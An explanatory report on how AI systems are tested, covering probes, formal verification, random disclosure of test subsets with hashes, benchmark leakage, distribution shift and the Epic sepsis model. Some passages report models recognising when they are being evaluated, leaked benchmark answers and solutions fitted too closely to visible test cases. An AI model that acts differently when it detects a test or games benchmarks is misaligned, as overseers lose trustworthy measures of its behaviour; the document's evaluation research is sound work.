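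(18/(γ²*r*²)) ln(12/η)

cases from actual use, and as many from the test conditions. For a flawless probe, a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 39,500 of each.

The comparison is unfair because the tester of an ordinary black box had no cases from actual use. With such cases, the tester could count the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 scored trips from the buyer's own driving would give the same margin and confidence without looking inside the car. Srivastava's figure is sufficient rather than necessary, and a better analysis might reduce it. But sampling actual use, not inspection, removes the earlier limits.

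A probe might still reduce the number of labels needed. In Srivastava's scheme, the probe counts how often the condition occurs in use, where nobody has to score the trips, and the failure rates with and without the condition come from the test trips. But 39,500 test trips would include only about four in snow, far too few to measure a failure rate. Srivastava overlooks this in his proof, which treats the estimate for snow as if it were based on all the test trips. A tester who deliberately collected enough snowy trips could make the scheme work, much as a clinic can reweight a developer's results by counting its own portable X-rays. For snow, weather records would work as well as a probe, but a probe is more useful for a condition that leaves no outside trace, such as a model's unspoken recognition of a test.

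A probe also has to be accurate on the cases where the tester wants to use it. Researchers fit probes to examples, so probes, like other learned systems, can be less accurate on cases unlike those examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious instructions to a language model, including one that reads the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. The probability that the classifier scored a randomly chosen malicious instruction above a harmless one was 0.997 on held-out cases from the training datasets, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

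*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) reports a similar result for a method of judging from a model's internal activity whether computer code is correct. On one benchmark, accuracy fell from 50% to 43% or 42% when the researchers fitted the method to other data, and on a second benchmark the source of the data mattered considerably more. A tester who relies on a probe therefore also needs test cases for the probe, with known answers about what the model was doing internally, and those answers can be harder to obtain than a diagnosis.

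### Formal verification

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a defined set. For the triage system, the set might be all images that differ from a given X-ray by at most two shades of grey in each pixel. If the X-ray has a million pixels, the set contains up to 5<sup>1,000,000</sup> images, a number with about 700,000 digits. One proof would cover all of them, including any that contain a hidden trigger.

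One method tracks ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a unit computes 2*x* − *y*, where *x* is between 1 and 2 and *y* is between 0 and 1. Its output must then be between 1 and 4. A computer repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the lowest possible final score for "urgent" is above the highest possible final score for "routine", the network gives the same answer for every image in the set.

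The calculated ranges are often too wide. If two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method uses only the two ranges and so allows any difference from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so the method may fail to prove something true. Exact methods avoid this by separately considering the combinations of units being on or off, but the number of combinations can double with every unit.

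A more basic limit is that somebody has to state the property mathematically. The proof about grey shades shows only that the answer stays the same. If the system wrongly marks the original X-ray as routine, the proof guarantees the same mistake on all its near-copies. An image from a different scanner is likely to fall outside the set the proof covers. The hospital wants to prove that the system marks every collapsed lung as urgent, but nobody can define a collapsed lung in terms of pixels.

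Verification is more promising when the inputs are a few numbers with a physical meaning. For example, a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions should never advise a descent towards an aircraft just below. An engineer can try to prove that the network follows this rule for every combination of speeds and distances in the design domain. In the triage system, the best candidate for verification is the ordinary software around the network. A developer could prove that, if enough radiologists are on duty, this software puts every X-ray in front of one within four hours of its arrival, whatever the network's answer. The network could still miss a collapsed lung, but the software would limit the delay before a radiologist saw the X-ray.

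## Does a disclosed subset represent the full test set?

Developers rarely show outsiders a whole test set. A hospital may see only 500 of the triage system's 10,000 test cases, because the X-rays come from real patients, each label took a radiologist's time, and a published case is a poor test of the next version. Suppose for simplicity that all 10,000 cases have labels. How much the 500 reveal about the other 9,500 depends on how the 500 were chosen.

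### Four ways to choose the cases

In a simple random sample, every possible set of 500 cases is equally likely to be drawn. The hospital can use the sample to estimate any figure for the whole test set, even one nobody had considered before the draw, such as the error rate on patients with pacemakers.

To draw a *stratified* sample, someone divides the test set into groups and picks cases at random from each. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and the sample contains 100 of those and 400 others. If the system is right on 82 of the 100 and 386 of the 400, its raw score is 93.6%. Weighting each group's score by the group's share of the full test set gives an estimate of 96.2% for the whole set. The developer has to disclose the group sizes to make this possible. The hospital also learns the system's accuracy on the 200 collapsed lungs to within about 5 percentage points,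 compared with about 23 for a simple random sample of 500.

Hand-picked cases can show that something happens, but not how often. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a set of 500 programming tasks on which many AI companies had reported scores. Software engineers checked 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Tasks that a good model keeps failing are more likely than others to be faulty, so this percentage can't be applied to the whole set. The audit establishes only that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, had such flaws. Checking a random sample of the other 362 would have allowed an estimate for the whole set.

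A developer can also use an algorithm to choose a subset of cases on which earlier models scored about the same as on the full set. A new model's score on this subset may predict its full score well if it succeeds and fails on the same kinds of cases as the earlier models. Otherwise, the prediction may be wrong by an unknown amount.

### The margin of a random draw

For a random draw of *k* cases from a test set of *N*, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

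√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*) × √((*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1))

where *p* is the accuracy on the whole set. The second factor corrects for the share of the set that the hospital has already seen. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, use the same correction in a study of shortened benchmarks. With 500 of 10,000 cases and an accuracy of 96%, the standard error is 0.85 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.7 points, so the accuracy on the whole set is probably between 94.3% and 97.7%. Disclosing 1,000 cases would reduce the margin to 1.2 points, and disclosing all of them would reduce it to zero. The hospital would still be uncertain about its own patients, because this margin concerns only the test set.

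The formula can also reveal a suspicious subset. Suppose the system scores 90% on the whole set but 98% on the disclosed 500. For a random draw the standard error would be 1.3 points, so the gap is about six standard errors. A random 500 should include about 50 of the whole set's 1,000 errors, but the disclosed 500 include only 10. The probability of drawing 10 or fewer is about one in two trillion, so chance does not explain the gap. The 98% is not a fair estimate for the whole set, whether or not the developer meant to mislead.

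A match between the subset's accuracy and the full test set's is much weaker evidence than a gap. A developer who knows all the results can pick 480 correct cases and 20 harmless errors to match a full-set accuracy of 96% exactly. The hospital needs to know that the developer had no influence on which cases were chosen.

### A protocol for disclosure

The developer and an outsider can arrange this in five steps:

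1. The developer fixes the full test set, numbers the cases, runs the finished system on them and records every output.
2. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which consists of the image, the label and the output, along with the counts for the whole set.
3. An outsider then draws 500 numbers at random.
4. The developer discloses all 500 records, including every failure.
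5. The outsider recomputes the fingerprints of those records and compares the subset's counts with those for the whole set.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one pixel changes the string completely, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same string. If the developer adds random characters to each record before hashing it, nobody can learn anything about the 9,500 undisclosed cases by guessing their contents and comparing hashes. The developer, in turn, can't swap a failure for a success after the draw.

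Fingerprints can also show whether the same data was used at different stages. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for testing language models on private data, warns that a dataset's owner could show auditors a good dataset and then use a poor one in the test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) combines fingerprints with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which establish a fact about hidden data without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could prove that 9,600 of the 10,000 recorded outputs match their labels, but this would not show that the labels are right.

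An outsider who draws the cases alone could also cheat, by telling the developer in advance which cases will be drawn. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a scheme that does not rely on one organisation. The developer registers a fingerprint with several independent servers, and a public source of random numbers later determines the sample. The paper identifies two main ways to cheat, which are backdating a fingerprint once the draw is known and registering several fingerprints under one name to show only the best result. With multiple registrations, a developer whose system has a true accuracy of 96% on the test set could typically report about 98% by choosing the best of 100 draws of 500 cases, even though each draw is random.

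The developer must not replace a drawn case, however awkward it is. If something makes disclosure impossible, such as a patient's refusal, the developer can report how much the missing cases could matter. If the developer withholds 10 of the 500 cases and the system is right on 470 of the other 490, its accuracy on all 500 is between 94% and 96%. The research group Epoch AI does this on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which covers its own runs of that programming benchmark. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its computers. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects a far smaller effect because other runs had already solved 11 of the 16.

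The counts are then easy to compare. The table shows what a developer might publish for a system that is 96% accurate, and the range that would contain at least 95% of random draws.

| | Whole set | Disclosed subset | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 500 | – |
| Errors | 400 | 23 | 12 to 28 |
| X-rays from a portable scanner | 1,500 | 71 | 60 to 90 |
| Collapsed lungs | 200 | 12 | 4 to 16 |
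| Missed collapsed lungs | 40 | 1 | 0 to 5 |

An outsider who compares many such counts should expect an occasional one to fall outside its range by chance. The subset also reveals little about the rarest errors. A random subset of 500 has a 13% chance of containing none of the 40 missed collapsed lungs, so the developer also has to publish the count for the whole set.

The draw also helps to check the whole-set counts. If the developer had recorded a wrong label or output for 100 of the 10,000 cases, the drawn 500 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. The hospital could find it by having a radiologist reread the 500 X-rays and rerunning the system on them. If all 500 records are accurate, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 59 of the 10,000 are wrong.

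However, a developer could remove difficult cases before fixing the test set, and the fingerprints would not reveal it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) therefore demands an audit trail with every published score. It would list what reviewers removed, any requirements missing from the task descriptions, and the precautions against leakage. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would report a second score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test without disclosing what the test contained, so no outsider could check the figure.

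### Experiments with shortened benchmarks

Running a language model on thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers have tried to replace full benchmarks with small subsets. Many methods use earlier models' results to choose the questions. One, *Anchor Points*, groups questions on which the earlier models' confidence tends to rise and fall together, and keeps one from the middle of each group.

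In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) compared methods for choosing small benchmark subsets with random sampling. They measured how often a subset ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark, and required agreement at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions, no method met this standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions. For models 2 points apart, no method with 10 questions was right more than 65% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. With 500 questions, even random sampling was right more than 90% of the time. Random sampling was competitive with the other methods at about 250 questions.

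Ranking two models is easier than measuring the accuracy of one. With 500 of these questions, the margin of error on a single score is about 4 points, but the subset could usually detect a difference of about 2 points between two models. Both models answer the same questions, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison. Ling and colleagues note that language models resemble one another in design and training data, so a subset that happens to be easy for one is usually easy for the rest. Testing more models on the same subset therefore does not average out the error, and a hospital that compares five products on one disclosed subset may overestimate the accuracy of all five.

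On 44 text benchmarks, Ling and colleagues found that a random 2% of the questions gave an average error of 7.4 points, and a random 20% gave 2.1 points. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which a few earlier models' scores best match their scores on a larger pool of questions. It reduced the average errors to 6.3 and 1.7 points.

A developer's newest system may differ from the models used to choose the questions. Ling and colleagues tested this case by choosing questions with one group of models and measuring the error on another. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

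| Method | Chosen with weak models, tested on strong ones | Tested on other model families | Tested on newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Random sample | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ZipBench | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Anchor Points | 5.6 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

Every method except BestRand did worse than a plain random sample. The comparison may be unfair to the more elaborate methods, which had only five earlier models to learn from in the main experiments and improved with more. But other studies report the same weakness. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that they were much less accurate on models stronger than the ones they had learned from. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods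 that had learned from weaker models on the strongest 30% of models, and all but one did worse than averaging a random sample. Zhang and colleagues had introduced the one exception, and it offered only modest gains in their own tests.

A developer therefore has little to gain from disclosing an algorithmically chosen subset. Outsiders also have a reason to distrust one, because a program that searches 128 subsets for the most typical could just as easily search for the one on which the developer's own system scores highest.

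*Effectiveness of dataset reduction in testing machine learning algorithms* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2020), hosted on NIST's website, ran four learning algorithms on five datasets and on random and stratified samples from them. Even very small samples usually exercised about as many branches of the program code as the full data did. They also did about as well on *mutation coverage*, a measure of how many deliberately planted faults the tests detect. Random and stratified samples did not differ significantly. These results are useful to a programmer who wants quick checks of the software that trains a model, but they do not show that a small sample gives a close estimate of the trained model's accuracy, which the study did not measure.

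### Leakage after publication

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test set it had published in August 2024, and advised other developers to do the same. Each task in the set gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, and the project's software tests determine whether the model's repair works. Experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for the set.

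OpenAI's other reason, besides the flawed tasks, was leakage. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description. OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not specified in the description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave roughly the version of the software that had introduced the parameter.

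This is strong evidence of leakage, but OpenAI did not measure how many points it added to any model's score. Publishing the benchmark was also not the only cause, since the bug reports and repairs were already on the internet. Disclosing 500 X-rays from a private collection carries a smaller risk, because the other 9,500 remain private.

According to Ganhotra, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks more closely and judged 200 broken (27% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34%). Even if only 200 tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least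 56 of them. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and leaked answers could each explain some of those passes.

*BetterBench* (2024) recommends that developers who publish test cases add a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that lets AI companies filter the files out of their training data and may later help show that a model learned from them. Developers can also encrypt the files and publish the key, which keeps automatic web crawlers from reading them. OpenAI recommends passwords and strict filtering for canary strings. These measures guard against accidental training on the cases but not deliberate training. A copy of a question on another website may also lack the string.

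### Public and private portions

Some newer benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, publish only part of their cases. SWE-Bench Pro divides its 1,865 tasks into public, held-out and commercial portions, according to the software company Tessl. If a model does much better on the public portion, leakage is one possible explanation.

The comparison is clear only if the split was random. SWE-Bench Pro's portions come from different collections of code, so one may be harder than another. Scores on small portions also vary more by chance. Humanity's First Exam has only 112 public questions, so even with a random split, the gap for a model that is right on about 95% of questions would have to exceed 4.5 points to rule out luck. The true threshold is higher because the questions come in families of similar variants. The competitions that Roelofs and colleagues studied showed little overfitting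 to reused cases, but entrants received scores without seeing the answers.

The protocol for the triage system produces a random split automatically. When the developer finishes the next version, an outsider can test it on the 500 published cases and on 500 new ones from the remaining 9,500. If it scores 99% on the published cases and 95% on the new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points. The gap is then nearly four standard errors, which strongly suggests that the published cases influenced the new version. The developer can then publish the second 500 and use others next time. The test set has enough cases for 20 rounds of this *staged release*.

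Under staged release, the developer can still train on the undisclosed cases because they are on its own computers. Preventing this requires confidential testing, in which someone else keeps the cases. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023), written for health applications by a group at the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a platform that runs developers' finished models on undisclosed data. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose that a public office send test inputs to the developer's system over the internet and publish the results in a register. Developers would know the test's goals and structure but not its contents. The ITU design better protects a test set that is used repeatedly, because under the public office proposal developers could record the inputs their computers receive and use them to prepare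 for the next test.

Scores can also reveal hidden answers, a problem ITU calls *leaderboard probing*. If entrants submit answers to known questions and receive an exact score, they can change one answer and see whether the score goes up or down. Testers can make this harder by rounding scores and limiting attempts.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test cases. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro in detail because it had the tasks and their tests. The tester can avoid much of this conflict between secrecy and inspection by collecting new X-rays for each version, keeping them secret until the test is over, and then publishing them. This is practical for a few hundred X-rays. For tens of thousands, the tester could instead keep one large confidential set, publish a random sample after each test, and replace the published cases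 with new ones from the same population.

### Disclosure as a legal duty

Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that a meaningful transparency rule must cover pre-release testing as well as an algorithm's code. But Yoo also notes that copyright, privacy and cybersecurity law restrict what developers may disclose about their data. For example, a law that required developers to publish a hospital's X-rays would have to address patient privacy.

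In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that current disclosure laws achieve much. They write mainly about training data, and see three gaps between the laws' aims and their effects. One is that the laws often require the wrong information. An auditor needs full access or a sufficiently large random sample to check whether data represent a group of people, but California's law on training data requires only a high-level summary.

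Enforcement is another gap. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures to American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels this way. California's training data law names no agency to enforce it, and violations carry penalties of at most $2,500 each. Under the EU AI Act, fines for breaking transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

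Even accurate disclosures may change little, because most consumers cannot interpret them and developers may relabel or cherry-pick datasets instead of improving them. Shen and colleagues therefore want laws to support intermediaries, such as journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can analyse the information for others.

These objections apply less strongly to test cases than to training data. An outsider can hardly tell from a finished model what it was trained on, but can run the triage system on a disclosed X-ray and ask a radiologist to check the label. If an outsider draws the cases at random from a fixed test set, the developer also can't cherry-pick them. Enforcement is still a problem, because someone with medical and statistical expertise has to supervise the draw, check 500 cases and have the power to act on the result. If a law required developers to publish "sample cases"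 without specifying who draws them, a developer could comply by publishing 500 cases its system got right.

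## Should test data resemble the training data or the expected inputs?

Developers often call a test set representative without naming the population it represents. If a developer discloses 500 X-rays drawn at random from its 10,000, a hospital can generalise from the 500 to the 10,000, but the random draw doesn't show how the developer obtained the 10,000. A high score is evidence that the system learned the pattern in its examples if the test set resembles the training data, and evidence of how well the system will work in use if the test set resembles the expected inputs. A test set can support one of these conclusions without supporting the other.

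Suppose the developer of the triage system trained it on X-rays from twelve city hospitals and held back some of the patients for testing. The system scores 96% on those patients and 88% on a large random sample from a rural clinic. Training seems to have worked for the city hospitals, so the clinic's patients, scanners or labels probably differ in some way that lowers the score. If the system had scored 88% on both, the developer would have more reason to improve the training. The developer therefore needs both scores to know what to fix, although the clinic can decide whether to buy the system from the 88% alone.

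*Datasets*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, describes an early case in which the training and test data came from different populations. In NIST's collection of handwritten digits, 2,000 US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high school students wrote the test digits. The makers of MNIST, a famous benchmark, later mixed the two groups' digits and split them into new training and test sets. A score on the original test set measured how well a system trained on the employees' digits could read the students' digits, while a score on MNIST measures how well a system trained on the mixture reads other digits from it. Neither score measures how often the system would misread cheques from a bank's customers.

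### What the two sets should not share

A test of whether a system learned its task should use cases from the same kind of population as the training data, but no case, person or source should appear in both. Any overlap lets the system score well by recognising what it has already seen. Removing exact copies is not enough. If every patient has five X-rays and the developer puts a random fifth of the X-rays in the test set, 99.8% of the test X-rays will come from a patient who is also in the training data. CheXNet's developers made this mistake in their first split.

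A shared source can cause the same problem. Suppose one of the twelve hospitals treats mostly emergencies and prints its initials in a corner of every X-ray. A system that learned to treat the initials as a sign of urgency would do well on new patients from the twelve hospitals and badly elsewhere. The developer could discover this by leaving whole hospitals out of the training data and testing on them. If only the same twelve hospitals will use the system, new patients from those hospitals are a fair test, as long as none of the hospitals changes how it prints its X-rays.

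Medical researchers call a test on data from outside the development sources an *external validation*. Many systems never have one. *Artificial intelligence in orthopedic trauma surgery*, a 2026 review, found some form of it in only 22 studies, or 15%. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review, found it in a third of studies. AUROC scores were often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the external data. *AUROC* is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

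### Three kinds of shift

Let *P*(*x*) be the frequency of each input, *P*(*y*) the frequency of each correct answer, and *P*(*y*|*x*) how often each answer is correct for a given input. Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which of these changes:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs. *P*(*x*) changes but *P*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, the clinic uses more portable scanners, but any given image would call for the same answer in either place.
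- *Label shift* is a change in the frequency of the answers. *P*(*y*) changes but *P*(*x*|*y*), the appearance of the cases with a given answer, stays the same. Collapsed lungs may be rarer at the clinic but look just as they do in the city.
- *Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and answers, *P*(*y*|*x*). The clinic might count even a little fluid around a lung as urgent because the nearest hospital is two hours away.

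Label shift changes how much users can trust an alarm. Suppose a system raises an alarm for 90% of X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 5% of those that don't. If 10% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, two-thirds of the alarms are correct. If only 1% do, about 15% of the alarms are correct, although the system is just as good at telling the two groups apart.

The categories overlap, because label shift also changes the right answer for ambiguous images. A shadow that turns out to be a collapsed lung half the time at the first location would be one only about 8% of the time at the second.

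Comparing images from the two places can reveal covariate shift and often label shift, since a change in the mix of answers usually changes the mix of images. Detecting a pure concept shift requires someone to label new cases by the clinic's own rules, because the images may be identical in both.

### How to compare two datasets

Practitioners would like better tools for these comparisons. For *Exploring ML testing in practice*, Song, Borg and colleagues (2022) worked with engineers at Axis Communications, whose software counts people in places such as shopping malls. The group ranked "How to test the dataset?" first among 12 questions, but a search of 180 studies found no perfect match for the company's needs.

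The simplest method is to tabulate the share of each age group, scanner type and answer in the two sets. The table shows where the sets differ, but only on factors that somebody recorded. The sets can also match on each factor separately and still differ in how the factors are combined.

A developer can instead train a classifier to predict which of the two sets a case came from, then test it on unseen cases. If the sets are equal in size, the classifier's expected accuracy is at most ½ + *D*/2, where *D* is the total variation distance between the two populations. An accuracy of 60% therefore means the distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error.

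Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did something similar at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asking GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It identified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of ordinary conversations. The difference between the two rates is also a lower limit on the distance, so the distance was at least about 0.93. But the model seems to have relied mainly on format, such as exam-style questions, and a classifier can show that two sets differ without showing that the difference affects the system's performance.

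A classifier that finds no difference may be a poor one. In another OpenAI experiment, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of records, one real and one containing simulated responses from software tools, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and this judge, so a different judge might still tell the records apart.

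*Kernel two-sample tests* do not require a trained classifier. A *kernel* is a formula for the similarity of two cases, for example from 1 for identical images down towards 0 for very different ones. The tester calculates

average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

With averages of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, the result is 0.08. The tester then shuffles the cases between the two sets many times and recalculates, to see how often chance alone gives a result this large. With a suitable kernel, the true value is zero only if the two populations are identical. But the test can easily miss a small group. If 1% of the clinic's X-rays come from an unfamiliar scanner and the rest match the test set, the value is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the X-rays came from that scanner. A kernel that compares raw pixels may also miss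 a difference that is obvious to a radiologist.

A test set copied from the training data would pass all these comparisons, so the developer also has to search for near-duplicates by finding the most similar training image for each test image and having a person check the closest pairs. Many healthy chests look alike, so some close pairs will be harmless. The search may miss two X-rays of one patient taken years apart, which only patient records can reveal.

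Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two sets are the same. Suppose 10 of 50 X-rays in a test set come from a portable scanner, compared with 18 of 50 at the clinic. The difference of 16 percentage points is not significant at the usual 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or a very large one. The same is true of some performance comparisons. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that models detected 77% of complete responses to treatment in internal tests and 73% in external ones. The interval for the external figure runs from 61% to 81%, which is compatible with no drop in performance or a serious one.

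To show that two sets are similar enough, the developer should decide beforehand how large a difference is tolerable, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of five percentage points and a true share of 20% in both places, this would take at least 500 X-rays from each. On very large sets, a significance test flags even trivial differences, as EASA's chi-squared check did on millions of rows.

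### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

In 2019, Recht and colleagues measured the larger of their accuracy drops, 11 to 14 percentage points, on ImageNet, a benchmark for image classifiers. They had collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had given the labellers the same instructions. The drop was equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. Because there were 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about one point of it. Overfitting was also unlikely, so the remaining explanation was a difference between the populations that the old and new images came from.

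Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching procedure. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people per image whether the label was right, and had chosen new images with about the same share of yes answers as the old ones. That share averaged 71% for the old set and 73% for the new. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each image, they got 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new, so the new images were harder than the first measurements had suggested.

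Ten answers give only a rough measure of how clear an image is. Most photographs in the unfiltered pool were less clear than those in ImageNet, so one that got eight yes answers out of ten was more likely to have been lucky. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model in which the matched set is a mixture. With *n* answers per image, a share

*n*/(*n* + α + β)

of the set has the intended distribution and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe how clear the images in the pool are. If both are 2, 29% of the matched set resembles the pool with ten answers per image, and 9% with 40. After correcting for the bias in the real data, the researchers could not explain 3.6 points of an original drop of 11.7. A developer who matches a test set to a clinic on one radiologist's rating of image quality risks the same error.

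*Datasets* concludes from the 2019 experiment that a benchmark's accuracy figures are valid only for its own dataset, although its ranking of the models may also apply to other data. A hospital could therefore use a benchmark to shortlist products, but not to predict how many mistakes a product will make.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at their own medical centre and measured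 an AUROC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

Different patients were only part of the explanation. The two groups also defined sepsis differently, which changed the relation between inputs and answers. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated it from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

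According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later study found that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before a patient's tests or treatment. It had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. This would have raised its score in a test on held-out patients with Epic's own labels, so Epic's figures could be good evidence that the model had learned its task but poor evidence that it would give useful warnings.

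The model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

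Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in use on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, while the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. All four systems had tuned the new version on data from their own past patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so the study can't show how much the local data helped.

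This result is good, but the alarm threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore get far too many or too few alarms. Only 13% to 26% of alarms were correct at those settings. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so detecting 60% of the rest meant detecting about 42% of all cases.

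### Recent comparisons of tests with use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. The gap between the two varies a great deal, even within medical imaging. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that commercial systems' detection rate for brain bleeds was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation studies. The drop was 13.4 points for bleeds between the skull and the brain's outer covering.

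Systems that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina have held up better. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2016 study reported that one system detected over 96% of cases and correctly cleared over 93% of people without the disease. *From validation to public health impact* cites pooled figures of 94% and 89% from 34 real-world studies. These studies cover various systems, so this is not a strict before-and-after comparison. The figures also leave out photographs too poor to grade. The task may suit these systems unusually well, because screening programmes take standardised photographs and agree on what counts as disease.

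In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models long engineering tasks and scored them both on cases they could see while working and on hidden cases. Across the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, the models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The gap was 10.6 points when the researchers had drawn both kinds of case in the same way, which suggests that the models had fitted their solutions too closely to the visible cases. It rose to 23.8 points when the hidden cases differed by design.

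Two tasks account for most of that larger gap, which is only 9.0 points without them. One was to develop a method of detecting faults in machine bearings that would work on unfamiliar machines, and the other was to fill gaps in satellite images of new regions. In these two tasks, scores were 67 to 70 points lower on the hidden cases than on the visible ones. Every solution to the bearing task scored perfectly on the visible cases, so a developer could not have predicted the drop from those scores. A difference between test and use can therefore be harmless or disastrous, and a developer may be unable to tell which from the original test. However, the 14 models ranked in almost the same order on visible and hidden cases.

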